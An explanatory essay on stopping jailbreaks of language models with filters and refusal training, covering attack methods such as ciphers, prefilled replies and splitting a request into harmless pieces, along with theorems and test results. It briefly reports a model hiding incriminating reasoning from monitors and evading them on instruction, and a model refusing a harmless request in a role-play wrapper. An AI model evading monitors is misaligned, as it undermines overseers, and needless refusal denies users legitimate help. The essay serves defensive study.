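# System-level filters and model-level training against jailbreaks: why both exist and when each works

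## What a jailbreak is and the two places to stop it

A large language model is a program that continues text. A person types a request, called the prompt, and the model produces a reply piece by piece. The reply depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and that stay fixed while people use the model. During pre-training, the first stage, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts a vast body of text well. The model learns much of what that text contains, including chemistry and programming that could help someone do harm. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights again to produce the behaviour it wants. That behaviour includes refusal, which means declining a request that breaks the developer's rules.

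A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Post-training usually leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and teaches it when to withhold that knowledge, so an unusual enough prompt may still extract it.

Developers can try to stop jailbreaks in two places. Model-level training changes the weights so that the model itself resists. System-level filters inspect prompts, responses or internal signals as these pass through the service, without changing the weights, and can block a request or send it elsewhere. A filter is usually a classifier, a smaller model trained to score its input as harmful or harmless. The large developers use both training and filters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra, lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection of misuse after the fact.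 Anthropic lists much the same measures for its model Claude Fable 5, plus access controls.

### One request, step by step

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, describes the layers in enough detail to follow a single request through them. Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks Astra to combine several software flaws into a working attack.

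1. Fast classifiers scan the conversation to find out whether it touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry, the fields in which OpenAI adds extra protection. They block nothing themselves; they pick out what needs a closer look, and this request does. Some are updated versions of classifiers that OpenAI used with earlier models. Others read Astra's activations, the intermediate values that the weights compute as the model works through a text, and so depend on the weights.
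2. Astra reasons about the request in writing, in a "chain of thought" that comes before the answer, and ought to refuse. This is the one step that lies wholly in the weights.
3. If Astra begins to comply, further activation classifiers, which OpenAI uses in higher-risk cases, may detect a harmful answer in the making. The service then stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, and either ends the answer or lets it resume. These classifiers sit outside the weights, but OpenAI trains them separately for each model, because activation patterns differ from one model to the next.
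4. A second model, the "safety reasoner", places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk part. This layer is stricter than Astra's own training. It stops chained exploit development for anyone outside OpenAI's trusted access programme, which gives looser safeguards to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.
5. The attempt can count against the account. Repeated attempts of this kind may lead to automated review, sometimes to human review, and from there to restrictions or a ban. None of that touches the weights.

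Research papers usually work with something simpler. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole service as

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is the prompt, the inner filter checks it before the model receives it, and the outer filter checks the answer. An attack succeeds only if both filters let it through and a judge, normally another model, finds that the final answer serves the harmful goal. The formula has no place for the account's history or for a check in the middle of an answer, so experiments built on it test only part of what a deployed service does.

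### What counts as a jailbreak

What counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer meant the model to refuse, and people dispute that. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots as proof of getting sensitive information from Fable 5 on explosives, cybersecurity and other subjects. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, and that a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance.

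Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", along with the dangerous ones (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A minor jailbreak only gets the model to answer requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. A developer has an interest in calling a jailbreak minor, but outsiders can check some of these judgements. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to a range of other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them could do it.

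A universal jailbreak is one reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of those requests, while OpenAI gives no number and asks only that the technique work across many prohibited requests without redesign. Universality matters because serious harm tends to take many steps. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with troubleshooting, so it is less concerned about a single answer that slips past one layer.

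Tests also differ in which layer a jailbreak has to beat. OpenAI's published jailbreak scores for Astra come from the model alone, with the production classifiers switched off. Xin and colleagues count only attacks that defeat both the model and the filters. A prompt that succeeds in OpenAI's test could therefore fail in theirs.

Prompt injection is a different attack, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page, turn the model against its user. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim and may have asked only for a summary. Usage varies, however. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) treats jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, and OpenAI calls a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions "direct" prompt injection. The distinction is still useful because the two attacks call for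 different defences. Banning the user's account makes sense for a jailbreaker but not for the victim of a prompt injection. A filter for dangerous topics may also miss an injected instruction to forward someone's email.

### Where the line falls

Copying a model's weights to another machine also copies its trained refusals, but not the text filters or account reviews around it. This gives a practical way to tell the two kinds of defence apart, though several common defences are harder to classify.

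A system prompt is text that the operator puts before every conversation, such as an instruction not to discuss weapons. It is best regarded as a system-level defence that is not a filter. It is separate from the model's weights, so copying the weights does not copy it, and *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists system messages alongside filters and classifiers as guardrails around a model. But a system prompt cannot inspect or block text. It works only as far as training has made the model obey it, so a jailbreak that overcomes the training may well overcome the instruction too.

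An activation probe is a classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations instead of its text, and it takes very little compute. It passes the copying test more clearly. It changes no weights and can block a response, so it is a system-level filter. But it is fitted to one set of weights, so a new model needs a new probe, and only someone who runs the model and has access to its internals can use one.

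A monitor that reads the model's reasoning also depends on the weights, though less obviously. The monitor is outside the weights, but the text it reads comes from them, so developers can weaken this defence without changing the monitor if a new round of training makes that text less informative. OpenAI runs such a monitor on Astra. It reads the chain of thought together with the model's actions, mainly to catch the model going beyond what its user asked for. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

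Fallback means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The system reroutes the request, but how much an attacker then gains depends on the second model's weights. When Fable 5's biology classifiers fire, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so can give a malicious user less help. The fallback model therefore needs its own safety assessment.

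Removing dangerous material from the training data is a model-level defense, even though a developer may well use a classifier to do it. The classifier finishes its work before anyone sends a prompt, and the resulting weights contain less dangerous knowledge. Luo and Han put data cleaning in the training stage, beside safety post-training, and the copying test gives the same result. Unlike refusal training, data cleaning aims to keep the model from having the knowledge at all.

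OpenAI has also built one true hybrid of the two approaches. It trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the service switches on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Astra learned the stricter behaviour in training, but the service decides when to use it, based on information that the model's weights do not contain.

### Why both exist

One reason both defenses exist is that the company that trains a model controls the weights, while a business that builds a product on someone else's model can often add only filters and a system prompt. Even a company that does both jobs gains from keeping them separate, because it can then offer the same weights on different terms. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards, and released Mythos with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted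 partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement. OpenAI has a configuration for vetted defenders, called Daybreak Blue, that raises Astra's completion rate on writing proof-of-concept exploits from 2.4% to 92%. A developer that relied on one fixed refusal for everybody would find it hard to make such exceptions.

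The two defences also work from different information. The model has the conversation, while the service can also have the account's history, other conversations and sometimes a verified identity. OpenAI notes in its threat model that a user can split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over sessions, accounts and products. Refusals cannot stop this if each request really is acceptable on its own. The service can also lack information it needs. Some requests to OpenAI's API carry no persistent conversation identifier, so its reasoning monitor cannot join them into one record. The model is often better at understanding what a prompt means. Hong and colleagues describe a family of attacks that disguise a request through ciphers, translation or code. These attacks succeed because the model can understand the disguised text, while a filter that checks only its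 surface cannot.

Filters are easier to change quickly. The export controls on Fable 5 came on 12 June 2026, and by 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic did not have to release a new model. OpenAI's recent gains in trained resistance came with a new model, Astra, which refused 91.5% of the time on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can also post-train an existing model again, but any change to the weights may affect everything else the model does, so it requires much more retesting.

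Training takes less computation per request than filtering, because a model trained to refuse needs no second model when it answers. Every filter takes some computation and may delay the answer. OpenAI describes its reasoning-based safety classifier as too slow and compute-intensive to run on everything, so it uses smaller classifiers to select what the larger one examines. In some circumstances the reasoning-based classifier runs asynchronously, alongside the answer, which saves the user from waiting but means that harm can happen before the check is finished. OpenAI acknowledges the same risk with the monitor of Astra's reasoning, which also works asynchronously and which the company runs at "significant compute cost".

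Weights can also be copied, either because someone steals them or because the developer publishes them. Anyone can download, run and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot make users keep any filter. Copies of the weights do include trained defences, although Hong and colleagues point out that someone who holds the weights can overwrite those defences by further training.

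These differences explain why developers would want both kinds of defence. Another reason is defence in depth, which means arranging several layers so that an attack must pass them all. If a harmful prompt has a 10% chance of passing each of two layers, and the failures are independent, it has a 1% chance of passing both. If the same prompts defeat both layers, the chance stays at 10%. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, to "decorrelate" them. Much of the case for layering depends on whether separate training achieves this, which is an empirical question.

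### What the numbers mean

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful content, as judged by a stated test. Luo and Han show that the term covers different calculations. One version divides successful attempts by all attempts. Another counts a harmful goal as reached if any of N attempts at it succeeds, then divides the number of goals reached by the total number of goals. Suppose there are ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The first version gives 5%, while the second gives 50% if the successes are spread across 50 different goals and 5% if they all fall on the same five.

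The number of tries matters even without a clever attack. When Luo and Han put plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open-weight model, it complied at least once on 58% of the goals within five tries and on 98% within 80. Hong and colleagues argue that a success rate applies only to the combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge that was tested, and that ranking methods without reference to that combination is misleading. For instance, they found that a low rate can mean that the model failed to carry out the disguised request, which is little evidence that the model is safe.

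A false positive is a harmless request that a defence blocks, reroutes or refuses. Both filters and trained refusals produce them. In OpenAI's biology tests, the share of severe requests that the model handled safely rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra, while refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. Even small rates can matter a great deal, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a filter wrongly stops 1% of the rest, it stops about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one it receives. Xin and colleagues pair each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. This is a harder test than everyday conversation, and probably a fairer one for researchers who work near dangerous subjects.

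Tests use two kinds of attack. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is revised by the attacker against the particular defence being tested. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but their results depend heavily on which model the attacks were designed for. On one of OpenAI's fixed sets of high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI warns that the prompts were designed to break earlier models, so the low figure doesn't reflect Sol's behaviour in ordinary use, and the gap doesn't show how much better Astra would resist new attacks aimed at it. To guard against memorisation, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had played no part in generating Astra's training data.

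OpenAI's adaptive test is more demanding. The attacker reads each reply and changes its approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every allowed attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better.

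Proofs can show what filters or training cannot guarantee under stated assumptions, and controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single defence. Red-teaming, which is an authorised attempt to break a defence in order to measure and improve it, can show what skilled people get out of a complete service in limited time. Records of deployed systems also show the burden on ordinary users and the speed of repair. The longer histories of biosecurity and cybersecurity can suggest which arrangements last against persistent opponents, but only by analogy.

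## What theory proves about filters and trained refusals

A request in cipher can pass a filter that can't decode it, even though the model can. Filters are usually much weaker than the models they guard because they have to use little enough compute to run on every request.

The argument that attackers can exploit this gap rests on four premises. First, the filter is weaker than the model. Second, an attacker can, with little effort, write a prompt that the model can decode but the filter can't. Third, the model will follow the instructions it decodes. Fourth, the filter has to let ordinary requests through, so it can't block everything it can't decode.

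The first premise usually holds. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that Llama Guard 4, a recent filter from Meta, has about 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models. Cost is one reason filters are smaller. Another is that a developer with a filter as capable as the model could offer the filter to users instead, and would then have to work out how to keep the filter safe.

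The gap also appears in practice. *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes how a team led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley used a simple cipher to get forbidden requests past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts when they were unencoded and 66% to 88% when they were encoded. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79% unencoded, so encoding had little room to raise the rate. Both filters are old, and a developer could respond with a bigger one. The theoretical question is whether a bigger filter would ever be enough to stop these attacks.

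### The filtering theorem

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, turned the capability gap into a theorem. Take any language model M and any source of innocent prompts, provided the prompts are varied enough. Then there exist a modified model M′ and a source of adversarial prompts such that:

1. M′ responds to an adversarial prompt almost exactly as M would respond to the harmful request hidden inside it.
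2. M′ almost always behaves just like M on innocent prompts.
3. No filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones noticeably better than by guessing.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. In the standard version, the puzzle-maker multiplies two secret primes to get n and picks a number r. The solver must start with r and square it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The answer is r^(2^t) mod n.

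Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so n is 77, and let r be 2 and t be 10. The solver has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle-maker knows the primes and can first reduce the exponent, 2^10, to its remainder after division by (7−1)×(11−1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16. With realistic primes and a large t, the solver's work grows in proportion to t, while the puzzle-maker's hardly grows. Nobody has proved that the solver lacks a shortcut, but decades of cryptographic experience support the assumption. Quantum computers would break this puzzle. The 2025 proof needed this particular puzzle, but the 2026 proof can use other time-lock puzzles if one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, also exist.

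In rough outline, the attacker in the proof locks a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like random digits. Generating varied text requires random choices, and the attacker uses the digits to make them. The resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. M′ recovers the digits from the text, solves the puzzle and responds to the request. To catch the prompt, a filter would have to tell the digits from truly random ones in much less time than the puzzle takes to solve, which the assumption rules out.

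No ordinary chatbot recovers the random choices behind a prompt and then solves a puzzle hidden in them, as M′ does, and Ball and colleagues accept that M′ may look contrived. They mainly reply that someone who builds a filter without access to the model's weights needs it to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That seems right for a regulator or a company that sells filters for other people's models. It is less convincing for a developer that trained the model itself and has good reason to think nobody built such a mode into it. The headline of Quanta Magazine's article therefore overstates the theorem, which proves that unfilterable models exist but doesn't settle whether any deployed model is one.

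The theorem covers only filters that are "much faster" than the model, meaning that if the model takes time t, the filter takes less than about t^ε, for some fixed ε below 1. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing time falls outside the theorem, even though it is weaker in the everyday sense. The theorem also leaves trained refusals in place when the filter fails. By the first property, M′ gives the answer that M would have given to the plain request, so if M refuses, M′ refuses too. The paper's title refers to this result as the impossibility of separating intelligence from judgment.

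Ball and colleagues prove a companion theorem for output filters, which check the model's answer. It holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. But it concerns harm that is hard to recognise from the text, such as a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. An attacker who wants weapon instructions may therefore need the answer disguised as well as the prompt.

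Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) analysed that case in *LLM Censorship*. They assume that the model can apply any reversible encoding the user describes, and that the user may know how to undo it. Any output could then be a forbidden text in code, so a filter that receives only the output must permit everything or nothing. They acknowledge that this proof does not cover a filter that examines the prompt and the answer together.

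Some defences rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a defence cannot simultaneously be continuous (treat similar prompts similarly), preserve the model's usefulness and make every output safe. Roughly, some prompts lie on the border between safe and unsafe, and the defence must leave some of them unchanged. The result does not rule out training the model, changing its architecture or giving up some usefulness.

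Giving up some usefulness is also the easiest way around the capability gap. A filter can detect that a prompt is in cipher without decoding it, and can block all such prompts, though this will block some harmless users too. This defense fails in the theorem because the adversarial prompts look completely ordinary, which is possible only because M′ has such unusual abilities.

### Whether probes escape the gap

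Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters without access to the model's internals, and in 2023 Glukhov and colleagues left methods that read internal representations out of their analysis. Activation probes are one such method, and even a tiny probe can benefit from all the computation the model has already done. If the model has decoded a hidden request, its activations should contain some trace of the meaning, so the simple form of the capability gap does not apply to probes.

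In a staged system like OpenAI's, a well-hidden request might never reach the slower check if the quick first stage read only text, so it helps that some of the quick classifiers are probes.

Still, a probe works only if it is applied after the model has done the decoding and the meaning is in a form that a small classifier can detect. None of these theorems guarantees that the meaning will be in such a form, or that an attacker can't find prompts that hide it, so how well probes work has to be tested by experiment. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats probes as evidence about particular systems and warns against generalizing from observed successes.

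### Harm from harmless pieces

Even a perfect reading of the model's activations would not help if the answer itself is harmless. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues observed that malicious software consists largely of functions that ordinary software also uses. A user can therefore request these functions in separate conversations, as in OpenAI's threat model, and combine them afterwards. In the extreme case, a service allowed to give only two different replies could still transmit a forbidden text one bit at a time.

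The user has to know how the pieces fit together. For example, someone can assemble a text from the letters of the alphabet only if they already know the text. So the argument is strongest when the pieces are hard to get but easy to assemble, and weaker when the attacker lacks the expertise to assemble them.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, made the argument measurable. They ask how much an attacker's belief in the correct answer to a dangerous question rises after talking to the model. If the belief goes from p to p′, the leakage is

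p′ × log(p′/p)

If the attacker's confidence in an answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the result is about 2.0, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't believe the answer.

They then had small models question a larger one that had filters on its inputs and outputs. The dangerous questions were multiple-choice items on hazardous biology and chemistry, which the filter flagged when it received them directly. With a small Llama model as the attacker, innocent-looking sub-questions leaked 0.59 on average in biology, against 0.28 for an established automated jailbreak. An attack typically took six exchanges, of which the filter flagged 0.03 on average for the sub-questions and 0.13 for the jailbreak. The sub-questions leaked more in all four comparisons, though in one the difference could easily have been chance. Answering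 multiple-choice questions correctly takes far less than making a weapon, so these results are better evidence of what filters miss than of danger.

Guaranteeing a limit on leakage can make a model much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a defence keeps the expected leakage of any single exchange to at most ε, the total over k separate exchanges is at most kε, plus a term for dependence between the answers that is zero in the simplest case. When that term is zero, a developer who relies on this bound has to set ε at 0.01 to keep the total over 100 exchanges to at most 1. Their mechanism meets this limit by sometimes returning an empty reply. If the worst possible exchange would leak 0.5, the mechanism may answer only 0.01/0.5 = 2% of requests, and the model's usefulness falls to 2% as well.

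A more selective mechanism could do better. The general bound on usefulness loosens as an honest user's question gets further from anything an attacker wants to know, so someone asking about tax returns could lose very little usefulness, though a virologist may lose a lot.

A filter or trained refusal that judges one exchange at a time cannot stop this attack without also refusing many harmless requests. The defender has to connect the exchanges through account histories and identity checks. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues likewise recommended user monitoring and access controls, and argued that censoring model outputs is more a security problem than a machine-learning one.

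### The elicitation bound

Trained refusals have an impossibility result of their own. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1−α)P₊

They assume a scale that scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Training makes α small. The theorem is that if α is above zero, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋, and that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

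(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. β measures how distinct the two parts are. On a geometric average, a sentence typical of the ill-behaved part is at least e^β times as likely to come from it as from the well-behaved part. γ is a negative number, and the ill-behaved part's average score is at most γ whatever the prompt. The prompt brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, where ε is a margin.

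Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for models in the Llama family. With log(1/α) = 20 (α is about two in a billion), β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the sum in the brackets is 20 + 2.3 + 1.4 = 23.7. Dividing by β gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If further training makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the sum grows by 6.9 and the result becomes 3.1, so the attacker needs four sentences instead of three.

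The reason is that a prompt acts as evidence about which part is producing the text. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved part multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β, so a series of them soon overcomes even a tiny starting weight. In a test on a chat version of Llama 2, the model became disagreeable after about three sentences, as the theory predicted, though being disagreeable is much milder than helping with a weapon.

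Wolf and colleagues extend the result to common safeguards. A protective system prompt forces the attacker to write more, in proportion to the prompt's length. The model's own refusals during a conversation also make the attacker write more. Generating n answers and returning the best-behaved one adds only log(n)/β sentences to the attack, which is less than half a sentence for 100 answers in the example above. The researchers also found that β was about five times larger after safety training than before it, and they conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

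The proof that a prompt can bring out a behaviour requires more than the behaviour having some probability. The ill-behaved part must stay bad after every possible prompt, and the two parts must stay distinct however long the prompt becomes. Training could undermine the second condition by teaching the well-behaved part to expect hostile text and refuse it. Such text would then stop being evidence for the ill-behaved part, and β would fall towards zero. The bound also applies only to behaviour, not knowledge. If a developer has removed dangerous material from the training data, a prompt may make the model comply but still produce incorrect chemistry.

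The prompts in this proof also consist of text typical of bad behaviour, so an input filter has a fair chance of catching them. The prompts in the filtering theorem pass the filter but leave the trained refusals intact. Neither proof supplies a prompt that defeats both layers of a real system. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) try to analyse both layers together. They argue that training usually makes harmful outputs rarer without making them impossible, and that a filter with limited computation will miss some of what remains. In their experiments, the rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters did more work, then levelled off above zero. However, they scored harm largely by keywords, and errors in such a crude score can produce a floor like this.

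### What the proofs leave open

The most general of the recent theorems, by Amer and colleagues, concerns perfect guards, which block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks the policy. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do harm when run is not, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will ever stop. If a policy is undecidable, any guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

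The infinitely many mistakes may all be on texts that hardly anyone would ask for. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of ordinary use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of permitted outputs as one likes, although no general method exists for building it. Real models also have a maximum output length, so the set of possible outputs is finite and a perfect guard is possible in principle.

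A monitor can enforce some rules exactly in practice too. If the harm is a specified action, such as a payment to an unapproved account, a monitor that observes every action and can stop it doesn't need to predict anything from the text. This helps with models that act through tools, but not when the text itself is harmful.

A low average error is a poor guide to how often attackers succeed, because they choose their prompts. In Amer and colleagues' analysis, the expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that come from attackers, times their chance of success, times the loss from a success. If one use in 10,000 is an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, a billion uses include 1,000 successful attacks. A developer can lower that number by improving the filter or the training, or by keeping attackers off the service.

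None of the theorems measures how much work it takes to attack a real model. In the filtering theorem, the adversarial prompts take little work to write, but only once M′ exists. The elicitation bound gives the length of a prompt but not the work of finding it, and Wolf and colleagues had to fine-tune a badly behaved copy of the model to write their prompts. The argument from harmless pieces comes closest to measuring this work, because lower leakage per exchange can force an attacker into more exchanges, each giving the service another chance to detect the attack.

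The theorems all rule out a general guarantee of perfect defence, whether developers train the model to refuse or put filters around it. They don't limit how hard a developer can make an attack. Anyone with enough time could break most encryption by trying every key, but people rely on it because that would take longer than anyone has. Only measurement can show whether jailbreak defences can get anywhere near that level of difficulty.

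## Experiments that train the model to resist

Developers usually teach a model to refuse in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it examples of good replies, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust the weights to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, another model scores them against human preferences or written rules, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. Both steps also include many harmless requests, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything.

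Safety training works well on plainly worded requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested the leading models of the time on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 answered none. Both models complied when the researchers disguised or reframed the requests.

### Why refusal training generalises imperfectly

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, one of which they called competing objectives. A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can add harmless-looking conditions to a request so that a refusal would break an instruction or produce very unlikely text. The conflict is partly built into the training, since the method behind GPT-4 penalised the model for drifting too far from its pre-trained form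 and so had to balance safety against pre-training from the start.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to read a code or an unusual format in which it has never seen a refusal. This is similar to the capability gap between a filter and a model, but here the gap is within a single model, between what it can understand and what it has been trained to refuse.

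The researchers tested both ideas with 30 prompting methods. One method set conditions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, and it succeeded on 25% of the requests with GPT-4. When they reversed the conditions, the rate fell to zero, as competing objectives would predict. To test mismatched generalisation, they encoded the requests. This worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 but only 3% on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't make sense of the text. GPT-4's greater capability therefore made it more vulnerable to this method.

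The most successful attacks combined jailbreak techniques. The best combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4, and the best one against Claude succeeded on 84%. An attacker who could try 28 methods on each request, and needed only one to work, succeeded on every request with both models. On a further 317 requests, the three best methods together succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

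Claude's results also show that training against a known attack can block it. Popular role-play jailbreaks never worked on Claude, though one of them worked on GPT-4 75% of the time. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play wrapper, which suggests it had learned to recognise the wrapper more than the harm.

These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the two explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines them and states that the specific reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining techniques a model can resist individually provide new evidence for mismatched generalisation.

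Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem of jailbreaks, and that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. This supports putting some of the defence in the weights, where it can draw on the model's full capabilities, though ordinary refusal training may not make good use of them.

### Refusals that depend on the first words

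Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it often doesn't. A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each one in light of what came before. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is therefore a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h)

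Suppose training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model will almost never give the harmful answer by itself. But if an attacker can get the first token written some other way, the model will continue the answer 90% of the time.

Several measurements suggest that real training comes close to this. The chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights began its reply to 96% of harmful requests with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology. Before safety training, the same model complied with 69% of harmful requests, but with only 2% when the researchers started its reply with the most effective refusal phrase. It had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help. Qi and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to each token of a harmful answer, and found large differences over the first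 few tokens and much smaller ones after that.

Training makes it easy for a model to learn to refuse only at the start of a reply. People who write example replies don't begin explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse, so the examples contain no refusals partway through an answer. Reinforcement learning scores only replies that the model writes itself. Once nearly all of its replies to harmful requests begin with a refusal, the model is rarely penalised for how it would continue a harmful beginning.

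An attacker can exploit the weakness directly if they have the model's weights or if the service lets them write the start of the model's reply. When its reply began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time.

To repair this, Qi and colleagues made 256 training examples in which a harmful request is followed by up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then abruptly by a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep its other behaviour the same. The attack's success rate fell from 42% to 3% with five supplied tokens, and from 57% to 4.5% with 40. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

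The repair also helped, though less, against an attack its training examples didn't target, in which a program searches for a string of characters to add to the request. That attack's success rate fell from 66% to 19% on one set of requests and from 37% to 18% on another. Qi and colleagues argue that the same shallowness helps explain why a little retraining can remove refusals, which matters most for open-weight models.

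### Adversarial training

Adversarial training turns attacks into training material. In its standard form, which comes from research on image recognition, the developer solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over a in A of L(θ, a(x)) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a harmful request, A is a set of allowed attacks, and a(x) is the request after attack a has altered it. The loss L is high when the model complies and low when it refuses. The inner step searches for the attack that works best on the current weights. The outer step adjusts the weights to resist that attack, and then the two steps repeat.

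With images, A can be small and precisely defined. A common choice lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. Even so, when Robey (2024) trained image classifiers with varying emphasis on robustness in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, more emphasis made them better on altered images but worse on unaltered ones.

Adversarial training is much harder for language because the set A would have to contain every way of wording a request, and the inner search is slow. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG, a well-known search method, runs 500 steps with 512 queries each to find a 20-token string. That comes to 256,000 queries for one attack, and adversarial training needs new attacks throughout. In practice, researchers train against one or two kinds of attack and hope the model will resist other kinds too.

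In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested how well training against GCG protects a model from other attacks. They compared R2D2, a version of the 7-billion-weight Mistral model trained against GCG, with an ordinary Mistral chat model on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. GCG succeeded 89% of the time on the ordinary model and 8% on R2D2. But for two attacks in which another language model rewrites the request, the success rates fell only from 86% to 69% and from 70% to 60%. Supplying the start of the reply still worked on R2D2 47% of the time.

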